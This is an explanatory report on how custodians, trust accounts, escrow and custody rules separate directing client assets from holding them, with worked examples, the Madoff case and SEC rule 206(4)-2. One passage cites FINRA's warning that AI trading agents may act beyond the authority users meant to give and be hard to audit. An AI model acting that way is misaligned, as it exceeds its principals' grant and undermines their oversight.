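# Separate Custody of Client Assets: Custodians, Trust Accounts, Escrow and AI Agents

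## Directing assets that someone else holds

In separate custody, one party decides what happens to assets while another holds them for the owner. This lets the first party direct the assets without being able to take them. The arrangement is common in managing other people's money. A pension fund hires a manager to choose its investments and a bank to hold them. A home buyer pays a deposit to an escrow agent, who passes it to the seller only once both sides have met the agreed conditions.

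The pension fund's bank is a custodian. CPMI, an international committee of central banks, defines custody in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as the safekeeping and administration of assets on behalf of others. US law on investment advisers uses the term more broadly, to include any authority to obtain possession of client assets. According to CPMI, assets held in custody can be lost through the custodian's insolvency, negligence, fraud, poor administration or inadequate recordkeeping.

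### Five roles that people run together

Saying that someone "has" money can mean at least five different things, as a share bought by a pension fund illustrates. The fund is the beneficial owner, so it receives the dividends and bears the loss if the price falls, even if the company's register shows a bank's name. The fund's manager has authority to direct the share, meaning the right to order its sale. That authority is discretionary if the manager need not ask the fund about each trade. The custodian holds the share in an account from which only the custodian can move it. Someone must also keep the record showing that the share belongs to this fund and not to another of the custodian's clients, and someone, preferably someone else, must compare that record with the assets actually held.

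Accountants separate several of these jobs inside a single organisation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, publishes the internal-control rules for federal agencies. Under GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), managers consider separating "authority, custody, and accounting of operations", so that, for instance, the official who approves a payment does not also hold the cash and keep the books. GAO acknowledges that this cannot completely prevent fraud, because two employees can collude. Separate custody puts the jobs in different firms, with different owners and usually different regulators, which probably makes collusion harder but does not rule it out.

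### One order under three designs

Suppose a client has $10 million at a bank and hires a manager to invest it. The manager decides to buy $1 million of shares in a shipping company. How the parties set up the accounts determines what else the manager could have done with the money.

| Design | Who holds the assets | Who records the client's share | Who can compare records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager holds everything | The manager | The manager | Nobody outside the manager's firm |
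| Pooled account | The bank | The manager; the bank records only the total | The bank or an auditor, for the total |
| Separate account in the client's name | The bank | The bank and the manager, each in its own books | The client |

When the manager holds everything, the client has moved the $10 million into an account in the manager's name. The manager pays a broker $1 million and receives the shares, but could just as easily have sent the $1 million to a landlord or the whole $10 million abroad. The bank would have had little reason to object, because the manager appeared to be spending the manager's own money. The client learns what happened from statements the manager writes. If the manager's firm also keeps $2 million of its own in the account, it is commingling, or mixing client assets with its own. If $500,000 then goes to office rent, nobody can reliably tell whose money it was.

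A pooled account is a single bank account that the manager opens for all its clients, with a title that marks the contents as client assets. Keeping those assets apart from the manager's own, in separate accounts and in the records, is called segregation. CPMI calls a pooled account an "omnibus account" and describes the assets in it as commingled, because the clients' assets are mixed with one another. This report uses "commingled" only for client assets mixed with the holder's own. If five clients have $50 million between them in a pooled account, the bank sees only the total, and only the manager's ledger shows that $10 million belongs to one of them.

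A bank can tell from the title on a pooled account that the money is not the manager's, so it can refuse a payment that is plainly for the manager's rent. But if the manager asks for $300,000 to pay a client who is leaving, the bank does not know whether that client exists or had $300,000 to withdraw. It also cannot see whether the manager is crediting profitable trades to a favoured client and losing ones to somebody else, because the total in the account is the same either way.

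With a separate account, the client signs a contract with the bank and authorizes the manager to buy and sell, but cash may leave the account only to pay for a purchase or to go back to the client. The manager places the order with a broker and instructs the bank to settle it. The bank pays the $1 million only if the shares arrive at the same time. This arrangement, called delivery versus payment, is usually meant to protect each side of a trade from the other, since without it a seller might hand over shares irrevocably and never receive the money. It also prevents the manager from using an instruction to buy to send cash out of the account without the account receiving something in return.

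However, the assets the client receives may be worth less than the price paid. The manager could buy $1 million of nearly worthless shares from a friend, and the bank would see a correctly settled purchase within the manager's authority. The manager could also generate commissions for a friendly broker by trading far too often. A custodian that carries out only permitted instructions stops the manager from taking the client's money directly, but it does much less to prevent bad or corrupt decisions within the manager's authority.

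### Why a bank deposit is a debt

The three designs differ most when a firm fails. A failed firm's assets go into its insolvency estate, which its creditors share. A client therefore wants to own assets outside that estate. The worst position is to be another creditor with a claim on the estate, as anyone with money in a bank account is when the bank fails.

In *Citizens Bank of Maryland v. Strumpf* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank account is "nothing more or less than a promise to pay", not money that belongs to the depositor and is kept at the bank. A customer had filed for bankruptcy while in default on a loan from his bank, with $5,068.75 still to pay. The bank froze enough of his checking account to cover what it said he owed. He argued that the bank had taken control of his property, which bankruptcy law forbids. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the bank had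 only temporarily refused to keep its promise to pay him.

A judgment on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, quotes the English case of *Foley v Hill* (1848), in which the judges described money placed with a banker as the banker's own, "to do with it as he pleases". That freedom lets banks lend deposits out. If a bank fails, the depositor has only a claim on its estate for any money that deposit insurance doesn't cover.

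The classic test for whether someone holds money as a trustee or only owes it as a debtor comes from *Henry v Hammond*, which Alexi's *Is a trustee of a trust or a debtor of the trust?* quotes from a Canadian judgment. A person who must keep the money separate and hand over that fund is a trustee, while a person who may mix it with other money, use it freely and later hand over an equal sum is only a debtor. Calling a payment by a special name does not change this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported an English appeal over transfers meant for a bank's customer, Zumax. The court found no trust because nobody had meaningfully segregated the funds, and a particular purpose for the payment was not enough by itself.

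### Three ways to stay out of the estate

A trust is the most general legal form for protecting a client. The trustee legally owns the property but has to use it for the beneficiary. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 507*, the state's version of a uniform rule, the trustee's personal creditors can't take trust property, even if the trustee goes bankrupt.

Bailment suits physical things. Someone who leaves a numbered gold bar in a vault still owns it, while the vault company has possession and must return that same bar. Shares used to work in a similar way, when paper certificates represented them and an owner could demand a particular certificate.

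Most investors in listed shares now have no such paper. A central depository records what each bank or broker holds, and the bank or broker records what each client holds, sometimes with more layers in between. No client can identify particular shares as their own. Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that the states enact, therefore created a legal interest for these clients called a security entitlement. It applies to clients of a "securities intermediary", which under CALI's *Article 8 Sections* can be a clearing corporation, a bank or a broker. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-503*, the intermediary holds a given security for its clients, up to the amount it owes them. Securities held this way are not the intermediary's property, and its creditors cannot claim them, except for certain lenders to whom it has pledged them, under section 8-511.

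The drafters' official comment, published with the D.C. Code (1997), describes the entitlement as a "package of rights" against the client's own intermediary and the property it holds. As a result, clients share that property in proportion to their holdings, regardless of who came first or whether there was once enough for everyone. The intermediary also keeps the practical power to transfer the securities, even wrongfully, but must then replace them. If it cannot, the clients may pursue whoever received them, but a buyer who paid and obtained control keeps the securities unless they colluded in the wrongdoing.

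This rule looks hard on the clients, but the drafters argued that the buyer may well be a pension fund or another broker acting for its own customers, so taking the securities back would often only move the loss from one group of investors to another. If clients could take securities back, buyers would also have to investigate every seller. An earlier rule of this kind, from an 1848 case, had led companies to demand so much paperwork from trustees selling shares that the sales became slow and cumbersome. The argument is persuasive for the market as a whole, but the individual client is left with an entitlement that protects securities the holder still has and does little about those already gone. The client therefore depends heavily on how the holder behaves beforehand.

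### What the client gets back

Return to the $10 million, and suppose the manager goes bankrupt a week after buying the shares, with their price unchanged.

If the manager held everything and was free to mix the client's money with its own, the client is a creditor. If the firm has $12 million left, including whatever remains of the client's assets, and owes $30 million in total, including its debt to the client, each creditor receives 40 cents on the dollar. A client owed $10 million would get $4 million, less a share of the costs and probably after a long wait. A contract requiring the manager to keep the money separate would make the client the beneficiary of a trust, with a right to take that money out ahead of the creditors. But the manager could have emptied the account alone, leaving the client little to recover through that right.

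The pooled account stays outside the manager's estate. If it contains the full $50 million and the ledger is sound, the client gets $10 million. If it contains only $45 million, the client's recovery depends on how the $5 million shortfall is shared. Suppose the whole shortfall is in the shipping shares, of which the clients should have $10 million but have only $5 million. Under Article 8, clients share the shortfall in each security separately, so this client loses half of its $1 million holding and recovers $9.5 million in total. A different rule would apply if the manager were a US stockbroker in liquidation. According to the D.C. Code comment, such liquidations divide all customer property by the dollar value of each customer's total position. Every client would then recover 90 per cent, and this one would get $9 million because it would share the other clients' losses on the shipping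 shares.

Both figures assume a reliable ledger. Without one, an administrator could find every dollar in the pool and still not know whom to pay.

With the separate account, the manager's bankruptcy barely affects the client's assets. The client revokes the manager's authority, appoints someone else, and still has $1 million in shares and $9 million in cash. The remaining risk is that the bank fails. The shares would stay out of the bank's estate, but the $9 million would ordinarily be a deposit, which is a debt the bank owes the client. A client worried about this could hold less cash and more short-term government bonds, for example.

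### Finding a shortfall before the failure

The main tool for catching a shortfall early is reconciliation, which CPMI defines as verifying that two sets of records issued by two different entities match. The separation matters because a manager who writes both sets can make them match despite a shortfall.

After the brokers Lehman Brothers and MF Global failed, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published its *Recommendations Regarding the Protection of Client Assets* (2014). It recommends that firms keep records showing the nature, amount, location and ownership of client assets clearly enough for an outsider, such as an auditor or insolvency practitioner, to verify them. Firms should also reconcile their records regularly with any third party that holds the assets, and daily with a central depository, and clients should receive regular statements. IOSCO also suggests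 that regulators require an independent auditor to report at least once a year on how well a firm's controls protect client assets.

How much this catches depends on the design. For the pooled account, comparing the bank's $45 million with the ledger's $50 million immediately exposes the missing $5 million. It does not expose a manager who has shifted $300,000 from one client to another, because the totals still agree. A client would have to spot that on a statement, and the manager writes the statements. The client with a separate account can compare the bank's statement with the manager's report line by line, provided the bank sends its statement directly and the client reads it. Even a daily reconciliation finds a payment only after it has been made, and the money can be out of reach by the next morning.

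Two questions therefore apply to every case, from Bernard Madoff's investment firm to the crypto exchange FTX: what could the person directing the assets do alone, and who would have noticed? The answer to the first is an informal gauge of that person's power. Both questions now arise for AI agents, which carry out actions such as trades or payments for a person. Robinhood (2026), a US broker, lets customers' agents trade from dedicated accounts but does not supervise the agents. Customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July 2026, according to The Information. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warns in *GenAI* that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give, and that their actions can be hard to audit.

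## Custodian banks and the fund manager's order

In most large investment funds, a custodian bank holds the assets and takes instructions from the manager. What the manager can do alone therefore depends on which instructions the bank will carry out and what it checks first.

A few very large banks do most of this work. BNY, based in New York, had $63.4 trillion under custody or administration on 30 September 2026, up from $57.8 trillion a year earlier (BNY, 2025). The total includes assets that the bank only administers, for example by keeping a fund's accounts. BNY also manages $2.2 trillion, so it holds or administers nearly thirty times as much as it invests.

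### What the bank agrees to do

Suppose the buyer of the shipping shares is now a mutual fund, which invests the pooled savings of many people. It has $10 million in cash at a custodian, and its manager wants to buy 10,000 shares at $100 each.

The fund and the bank will have signed a custody agreement long before this order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, explains these agreements in its handbook for examiners, *Custody Services* (2002). The OCC still applies the handbook, though some of its timetables are out of date. The handbook describes custody relationships as "essentially directed agencies", in which the bank is an agent acting on the customer's instructions. Under the OCC's rules a custodian is generally not a fiduciary, so it does not normally owe the fund the kind of judgement that a trustee would. That changes if the bank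 makes its own investment decisions, for example about the cash that borrowers of the fund's securities post as collateral.

The bank has to know whose instructions to follow, so the agreement normally comes with a list of authorised signatories, the people at the fund and at the manager who may instruct the bank. The list gives their specimen signatures or system credentials and often limits what each person can order. A careful fund lets the manager's staff settle purchases and sales but does not let them send cash or securities anywhere else. This limit probably protects the fund more than any later step in the process.

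The bank verifies identity by checking a credential. If a thief sends an instruction using an authorised person's stolen login, it may look valid unless the bank also phones someone to confirm.

### From the order to the settled trade

The manager places the order with a broker, who finds a seller at $100. The custodian usually has no part in this. By the time it learns of the trade, the fund has committed to paying $1 million, and nobody at the bank has considered whether the shipping company is a good investment or whether the manager is related to the broker.

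The manager then instructs the custodian to settle, giving the security, quantity, price, broker and date. The OCC expects the instruction to be clear, in an agreed format and properly documented, whether it arrives electronically, in writing or over a recorded phone line. Large managers typically use SWIFT, a bank-owned messaging network. SWIFT uses different message types for receiving shares against payment and for delivering shares without payment, so the bank can check both that the sender is genuine and that this sender may give this type of instruction.

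The custodian receives the broker's version of the trade separately. In the process the OCC describes, the central depository forwards the selling broker's confirmation to the buyer's custodian, which compares it with the manager's instruction and affirms the trade if the two match. If they differ, for example in the number of shares, the custodian can reject the trade with the message "DK", for "don't know". In other markets, the buyer's and seller's custodians make similar comparisons. Matching is good at catching mistakes, and it stops either side from inventing terms. But it only tests whether the two sides agree, so the records still match if the manager and the broker both write $110 for a share worth $100.

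Next, the custodian checks that the fund has the cash for a purchase, or will have it by the settlement date, and that it has the shares for a sale. These checks protect the bank as well as the fund, because the bank ends up lending the money if it is missing when the shares arrive. Some customers try free-riding, which means buying securities with no money and paying for them by selling the same securities, usually on the same day.

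The trade settles by delivery versus payment. The depository credits 10,000 shares to the custodian's account, and $1 million goes to the seller's side. US share trades have settled one business day after the trade since May 2024, whereas the OCC's handbook was based on three. Faster settlement shortens the period in which the other side could default, but it also gives people less time to check an odd instruction.

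The custodian now records the 10,000 shares as the fund's and deducts $1 million from the fund's cash balance. In some foreign markets, custodians make these entries on the date settlement is due, even if the shares have not arrived, and reverse them if the trade fails. A fund's statement can then briefly show shares that the custodian does not have.

Finally, the custodian reconciles its records with the depository's. The OCC expects it to do this every day that a position changes, and to reconcile all positions at least once a month. The employee who does this should not also be able to move assets, or they could take shares out of the depository and then certify that the books balance. The fund's accountants can also compare the manager's records with the bank's.

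### Instructions to send something for nothing

Delivery versus payment does not cover every instruction. A free delivery moves securities out of the account with no payment in return, so a dishonest manager could use one to steal from the fund. Banks can't refuse all free deliveries, because they have ordinary uses, such as moving a fund's holdings to a new custodian.

The OCC distinguishes active controls, where two people must authorise a transaction before anyone enters it, from passive controls such as reconciliation, which find problems afterwards. Active controls seem much better suited to free deliveries, because a thief may have sold the shares before anyone reads the evening report, and an innocent buyer could usually keep them.

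Requiring two people to approve a free delivery (a transfer of securities without payment in return) may not help if both work at the bank and only confirm that the manager signed. A fund can instead require its own officers to approve every free delivery, or allow free deliveries only to accounts it named in advance. Either rule stops the manager from emptying the account alone.

### Section 17(f) and the fund's own vault

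Section 17(f) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires every registered management company, the legal category covering most US mutual funds, to "place and maintain" its securities with a permitted holder. The holder can be a bank that meets certain conditions or a member firm of a national securities exchange, which in practice means a broker. The fund may also keep the securities itself, but only under rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

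The SEC's rule 17f-2 (eCFR, *Custody of investments by registered management investment company*) makes the last option unattractive. The fund must still deposit the securities for safekeeping with a bank or another supervised company. Its board may give at most five people access, and two of them must go together. An independent accountant must examine the securities at least three times a year, at least twice without warning.

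The same rule also covers a fund that has hired a bank, if the fund's officers or agents can withdraw investments from the bank merely by signing a receipt. The rule treats that fund as holding the investments itself. Custody under the rule therefore depends on who can remove the assets as well as on who stores them.

These provisions date from a time of paper certificates. On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed new custody rules for investment advisers and funds, which are not yet final, as Newsfile's *SEC Proposal Would Address How Investment Advisers and Funds Can Custody Crypto* (2026) announced. According to HedgeCo's *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026), the proposal would accept state trust companies as custodians and permit self-custody of crypto assets in limited circumstances. For an adviser, self-custody means holding the clients'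 assets itself. The SEC would allow this because custodians may take many months to support a newly created crypto asset. That delay is a real problem, but the exception would remove the outside holder for assets that can be especially quick to steal.

### The EU depositary

European Union law calls the equivalent institution a depositary and gives it more duties. The UCITS directive covers funds sold to the general public, and the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive covers most other funds, including hedge funds and property funds. Under both directives, a fund has a single depositary, and the fund's manager cannot act as depositary.

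The depositary holds the fund's shares and bonds, much as a US custodian does. Some assets, such as a building, cannot be held in a custody account, so the depositary verifies and records the fund's ownership of them. It also monitors the fund's cash, including cash in accounts at other banks. A custodian that sees only its own accounts can miss money that never reaches them.

A depositary must also carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with the law or the fund's rules. Suppose those rules allow at most 10 per cent of the fund in any one company, and the manager buys enough shares in a shipping company to reach 15 per cent. The depositary must have procedures for catching the breach, although it may catch it only after the trade. A US custodian would ordinarily just settle the purchase. The OCC lists compliance monitoring among the extra services that a custodian may sell,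 so a US fund can pay for something similar.

The bigger difference is who bears a loss. If a share or bond in custody disappears, the depositary must return an identical one, or its value, without undue delay. It is excused only if it can prove that the loss was caused by an external event beyond its reasonable control, and that it could not have avoided the consequences despite all reasonable efforts. Fraud by its own employees would not qualify. For other losses, the fund has to show that the depositary negligently or intentionally failed in its duties. EU lawmakers wrote these rules after European funds lost money they had passed to Madoff, who was supposed to be holding it.

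### When the custodian uses another custodian

BNY offers custody in more than 100 markets. A global custodian usually reaches a foreign market through a local bank, called a sub-custodian, which has an account at that country's central depository. If the shipping company were listed in Athens, the global custodian might record the fund's 10,000 shares under the fund's name. The Greek bank might record them as part of 400,000 shares under the global custodian's name, and might not know the fund exists.

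Each extra link adds another firm that could fail, steal or make a mistake. The OCC warns that a global custodian may have difficulty obtaining its customers' securities if a sub-custodian fails. It expects the global custodian to check the sub-custodian's finances, insurance and internal controls before signing a contract, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It also suggests asking how likely a US court's judgment is to be enforceable against the sub-custodian.

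If an employee of the Greek bank steals the 10,000 shares, a US fund's legal position depends heavily on its custody agreement. SEC rule 17f-5 requires the fund's board, or someone it appoints, to determine that a foreign custodian will take reasonable care of the assets. But if the global custodian promised only to choose and monitor the local bank carefully, and did so, the fund may have to pursue the Greek bank directly.

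For a UCITS fund, the depositary must replace the shares, at a cost of about $1 million, and then try to recover the money from the Greek bank. Delegating custody does not reduce the depositary's liability, and a contract cannot exclude it. But the rules for hedge funds and other alternative funds let a depositary transfer this liability to the sub-custodian by contract, under strict conditions.

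The UCITS rule seems better for investors, because it puts the loss on the firm that chose the local bank and is best able to supervise it. But investors presumably pay for that protection through higher fees, and depositaries have a reason to stay out of countries where they don't trust the local banks.

### Paying $110 for something worth $100

The manager can still agree to a bad price, for example by arranging to buy the 10,000 shipping shares from an accomplice for $110 each when they are worth $100.

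| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000,000 | $8,900,000 |
| Shares, at $100 each | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total value of the fund | $10,000,000 | $9,900,000 |

The fund has lost $100,000, or $10 per share, which the accomplice can split with the manager. An authorised person sent the instruction in the right format. It matched the seller's instruction, the fund had enough cash, and the shares arrived as the money left. When the custodian reconciles, its own records and the depository's both show 10,000 shares.

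A strict duty to restore lost securities would not help either, because the fund still has every share it bought and has lost only value. The EU depositary would be liable only if it had failed in some other duty.

The manager can also do this in reverse, by selling the accomplice something worth $100 for $90. The amount the manager can extract depends on how wrong the price can be before somebody notices, so it can be more than $10.

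The pre-settlement checks the OCC describes do not include comparing the trade price with the market. A custodian could add this check and already has some of the information, since the OCC includes pricing the customer's positions among a custodian's core services. But blocking trades on price would make the custodian partly responsible for investment decisions, and the manager might have a good reason to pay more than the last quoted price, such as buying a large block of shares at once.

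Custodians can also have a financial interest in the prices their clients get. A fund that buys foreign shares needs foreign currency, and may give its custodian a standing instruction to supply it. In 2015 BNY, then called BNY Mellon, agreed to pay $714 million to settle US claims over this service. As custodian, the bank had profited by giving clients exchange rates at or near the worst of the trading day while telling them that it offered the best rates.

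### Who else looks at the price

Ordinary valuation exposes the problem quickly for a widely traded share, because a mutual fund values its holdings every business day. If the shipping shares close at $100, the fund records an immediate loss on those it bought at $110, and an accountant or a director can ask why.

Many assets have no such price. US accounting rules sort valuations by the information behind them. Level 1 uses quoted prices in active markets for identical assets, Level 2 uses other observable information, such as the prices of similar bonds, and Level 3 relies on information that outsiders cannot observe. A manager who buys a Level 3 loan for $110 may also be the main source of the estimate that it is worth $110. The corrupt purchase might serve as evidence for that value. An independent valuer helps only if the valuer uses information that did not come from the manager or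 the accomplice.

Best execution rules address the same problem at the time of the trade. They require a manager to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for the client, considering price, costs and the likelihood of completing the trade. A compliance team can compare what the fund paid with other quotes or trades from the same hour. This comparison works well for a listed share but much less well for a bond that hasn't traded for months.

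Other rules restrict trades based on how the buyer and seller are related. WilmerHale's *Long Awaited SEC Proposal Would Restore Fixed-Income Cross Trading for Registered Funds* (2026) explains that section 17(a) of the Investment Company Act generally bars a fund's affiliates, and their affiliates, from knowingly trading with the fund on their own account. Two funds with the same adviser and board normally count as affiliates, so a trade between them, called a cross trade, needs an exemption.

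A complete ban on cross trades, in which two funds run by the same manager trade with each other, would cost the funds money. Suppose dealers will buy a bond for $99 and sell it for $101. If one fund sells to a dealer and the other buys from a dealer, each does $1 worse than if they had traded with each other at $100. But if the manager sets the price of the cross trade at $104, the buying fund overpays by $4 and the selling fund gains $4. A manager who earns higher fees from the selling fund might be tempted to do this.

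SEC rule 17a-7 deals with this by setting the price. If a security has no exchange price, the funds must use the average of the highest independent bid and the lowest independent offer, which is $100 here. The board must adopt procedures and determine every quarter that all cross trades followed them. However, the rule covers only securities with readily available market quotations, and in 2021 the SEC defined that phrase so narrowly that most bonds no longer qualified.

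On 9 October 2026 the SEC proposed to let funds cross-trade most bonds again. Funds could price a cross trade at the value they already use to value their own shares, or at a current market price from an unaffiliated source. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises fund managers, argues that investors have been paying dealers' spreads unnecessarily. That seems right, but the proposal would also move oversight from the board to the fund's chief compliance officer. A compliance officer can probably examine trades more closely than a board that meets quarterly, but often works for the manager whose trades need checking.

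The ban on trades with affiliates does not cover an accomplice who has no formal connection to the fund. The law also forbids the manager to take a secret payment for arranging the trade, but that rule can be enforced only if someone discovers the payment.

In 2013 the SEC accused employees of Direct Access Partners, a New York brokerage, of paying kickbacks to María de los Ángeles González de Hernández, a finance official at Venezuela's state development bank, BANDES. She sent the bank's bond trades to the brokerage, which earned more than $66 million from them by marking up the prices. González pleaded guilty to related criminal charges later in 2013. According to the SEC, the brokerage twice bought bonds from BANDES in January 2010 and sold them back the same day, leaving BANDES with the same bonds and about $10.5 million less in cash. Comparing BANDES's bond holdings before and after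 those trades would have shown nothing wrong. A routine SEC examination of the brokerage uncovered the scheme.

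## Madoff and the US custody rule for investment advisers

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who also managed money, told clients he had bought shares for them when he had not. His firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, gave the investment advice, supposedly executed the trades, held the assets and wrote the clients' statements. It could invent trades for years because clients received no record of them from anyone else.

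### Trades chosen after the fact

Clients' money went into a JPMorgan Chase bank account that Madoff's firm controlled. Madoff paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, which made the business a Ponzi scheme. A small group of employees looked up old share prices and picked trades that would have earned the returns he wanted to report. If a share closed at $100 on 3 March and at $104 on 20 March, the staff could print a statement at the end of the month showing that a client had bought it on the 3rd and sold it on the 20th, for a gain of 4 per cent.

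The firm also had a real business trading shares with other brokers, which made it look credible. Its auditor, David Friehling, ran a tiny suburban practice. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that he had not properly audited the firm.

The central depository's records could have exposed Madoff at any time. In a 2009 investigation of the SEC's failure to catch him, the agency's inspector general found that on one day in January 2005, a single client fund supposedly owned about $2.5 billion of large-company shares, while the whole firm had less than $18 million of such shares at the depository. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated him several times, but its staff never verified his trades with an independent third party. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the depository and assumed they would catch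 him within days. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when clients asked for more money than was left.

### Custodians that handed custody back

Many investors reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it to him to manage. These funds often had a well-known bank as custodian, so their documents showed a separation between manager and custodian that Madoff's direct clients lacked. But Madoff insisted on holding the assets himself, so the banks appointed his firm as their sub-custodian.

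The bank's records were then of little value because the bank copied them from Madoff's reports. If he reported that a fund owned $200 million of shares, the bank entered that figure in its books and the fund's accountant took it from the bank, so all three sets of records agreed.

Units of HSBC and UBS served European feeder funds on these terms. HSBC twice hired the accounting firm KPMG to review Madoff's operation. KPMG warned in 2006 and again in 2008 about the risk of fraud, including the possibility that the trades were a sham, but HSBC left the assets with Madoff. In October 2025, HSBC set aside $1.1 billion after Luxembourg's highest court rejected part of its appeal in a lawsuit by Herald, one of the funds.

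### What clients lost and recovered

The last statements, for November 2008, showed balances of about $64.8 billion, most of which had never existed. Clients who filed claims lost about $17.5 billion in principal, meaning their deposits minus their withdrawals. Wider estimates of lost principal are closer to $20 billion.

Irving Picard, the trustee liquidating the firm, ignored the account statements and counted only the cash each client had deposited and withdrawn, and the courts upheld this method. A client who had deposited $10 million and withdrawn $4 million had a claim for $6 million, even if the last statement showed $25 million. A client who had deposited $10 million and withdrawn $15 million had no claim, and Picard could sue for some of the $5 million profit, because it was other clients' money.

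By 2025 Picard had recovered nearly $15 billion, much of it from investors who had taken out more than they put in. By its final payment in December 2024, a separate Justice Department fund had paid $4.3 billion to about 40,000 victims, many of whom had invested through feeder funds. These are very good results for a Ponzi scheme, but they took more than 15 years and extensive litigation, and victims were not compensated for the returns they could have earned elsewhere.

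### Rule 206(4)-2, step by step

The SEC already had a rule about advisers' custody of client assets. It adopted the first version in 1962, according to *Statement on Proposed Rules Regarding Investment Adviser Custody* by Gensler (2023), then the agency's chairman. The rule was originally meant, at least in part, to protect clients if an adviser became insolvent. *Statement on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets Proposal* (Crenshaw, 2023) quotes the early aim of insulating clients' assets from the adviser's "financial reverses". The current version, rule 206(4)-2, applies to advisers registered with the SEC and works in five steps.

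Under the definition adopted by the SEC (2003), an adviser has custody if it holds client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or has "any authority to obtain possession of them". Holding a client's share certificate for an afternoon counts. So does acting as both adviser and general partner of an investment partnership, because a general partner can usually spend the partnership's money. An adviser that receives assets by accident does not have custody if it returns them to the sender within three business days.

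Second, an adviser with custody must normally keep the assets with a qualified custodian, such as a bank, a registered broker or a futures broker. A foreign institution also qualifies if it keeps customers' assets separate from its own. The account must be in the client's name, or in the adviser's name as agent or trustee for its clients. Keeping certificates in the adviser's own safe-deposit box at a bank doesn't satisfy the rule, because the bank cannot report to clients on what is inside.

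Third, the custodian must send a statement directly to each client at least quarterly, not through the adviser. The SEC (2010) requires the adviser to make "due inquiry" into whether this happens. The adviser can do this by getting a copy of what the client received, but not by finding the statement on the custodian's website, because that shows only that it is available. If the adviser also sends its own statements, it must urge clients to compare the two. Sending statements directly was difficult for pooled accounts, and the SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017) gave advisers extra time to convert them when direct statements became compulsory.

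Fourth, an independent accountant must verify the assets once a year, on a date the accountant picks without telling the adviser. The accountant confirms holdings with the custodian, and balances, deposits and withdrawals with clients. The accountant has 120 days from that date to file a certificate with the SEC, but must report any material discrepancy within one business day of finding it.

The fifth step applies when the custodian is the adviser itself or a related firm. The adviser must then obtain a report on the custodian's internal controls from an accountant registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, and subject to its regular inspections. The accountant must also check that the custodian's records agree with those of an unrelated custodian, such as a central depository, which nobody did in Madoff's case.

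An adviser to an investment fund can skip the surprise examination and the individual statements if an independent accountant audits the fund every year and investors receive the audited accounts. Funds usually use this option.

### What the SEC relaxed in 2003 and restored in 2009

Before 2003, an adviser with custody had to undergo a surprise examination every year. The SEC dropped this requirement for advisers whose qualified custodians sent statements directly to clients. The change made some sense for an adviser using an unrelated bank, because clients could do much of the checking themselves. But advisers that were also banks or brokers could act as their own qualified custodians. In May 2002, 647 registered advisers were also brokers and 77 were banks or departments of banks.

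When an advisory firm was also the custodian, the custodian's statements came from the adviser itself. Madoff's firm was a registered broker, and in 2006 it also registered as an adviser. Under the 2003 version of the custody rule, the statements it was fabricating would have excused it from the surprise examination.

The SEC amended the custody rule on 30 December 2009, a year after Madoff's arrest. The amendments removed the option for an adviser to send account statements to clients itself, brought back the surprise examination for most advisers with custody, and added the internal control report. The SEC had originally proposed surprise examinations for every adviser with custody, including those that had it only because they deducted their own fees. It received more than 1,300 comment letters, about 1,100 of them nearly identical letters from small advisory firms. As most commenters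 had asked, it exempted advisers that had custody only because of fee deduction. It also exempted some advisers whose related custodian operates independently of them.

The 2009 rule still allows a firm to both advise clients and hold their assets, as Madoff's firm nominally did. The SEC said it wanted to encourage independent custodians, but it did not require them. Requiring them would have forced many ordinary brokers to give up either advice or custody, so the compromise is understandable. Under the rule, an honest accountant comparing Madoff's books with the depository's would have found the fraud in a day. A corrupt one might have covered it up, although PCAOB inspections, which Friehling's practice had never faced, would have made that riskier.

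### When directing becomes holding

Most US advisers don't hold client assets themselves, so for them the important part of the definition of custody is "authority to obtain possession". The SEC and its staff have had to apply it to many small powers that clients give advisers for convenience. Whether such a power counts as custody depends mostly on whether the adviser can choose where the assets go.

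| What the adviser can do | Custody? | Surprise examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Order trades that settle by delivery versus payment | No | No |
| Move assets between the client's own accounts, as the client has specified in writing | No | No |
| Have money sent to the client's address, without power to change that address | No | No |
| Deduct its own fee | Yes | No, if this is the only reason |
| Pay a third party under a client's standing letter | Yes | No, if it meets the staff's conditions |
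| Write checks on the client's account | Yes | Yes |
| Log in with a password that permits withdrawals to others | Yes | Yes |

In 2003, several commenters asked the SEC to exclude fee deduction from its definition of custody. The agency refused because clients would lose the statements they need to check the fee. Suppose a client with $10 million pays 1 per cent a year, or $25,000 a quarter, and the adviser takes $40,000. The custodian may well pay it, since it often doesn't know the agreed rate. But its statement will show the $40,000 withdrawal, so the client can object. If an unrelated custodian calculates and deducts the fee itself, the adviser does not have custody.

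A standing letter of authorisation lets an adviser send a client's money to a named third party, such as a school or a mortgage lender, without asking each time. SEC staff decided in 2017 that this counts as custody, even though the client has chosen the recipient, because the adviser controls the timing and sometimes the amount. But they waived the surprise examination if several conditions hold. The client must sign an instruction naming the recipient, and only the client can change it. The custodian must verify the instruction, tell the client promptly after each transfer, and send a reminder every year. The adviser must keep records showing that the recipient is not related to it. These conditions prevent most ways of stealing with such a letter, though an adviser could still pay the named recipient too much or too early.

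A client's password can also give an adviser custody. An adviser may want the login for a client's pension account just to rebalance the investments. According to the SEC staff, the adviser has custody if the login also lets it withdraw assets or transfer them to an account that isn't in the client's name, even if it promises not to do so.

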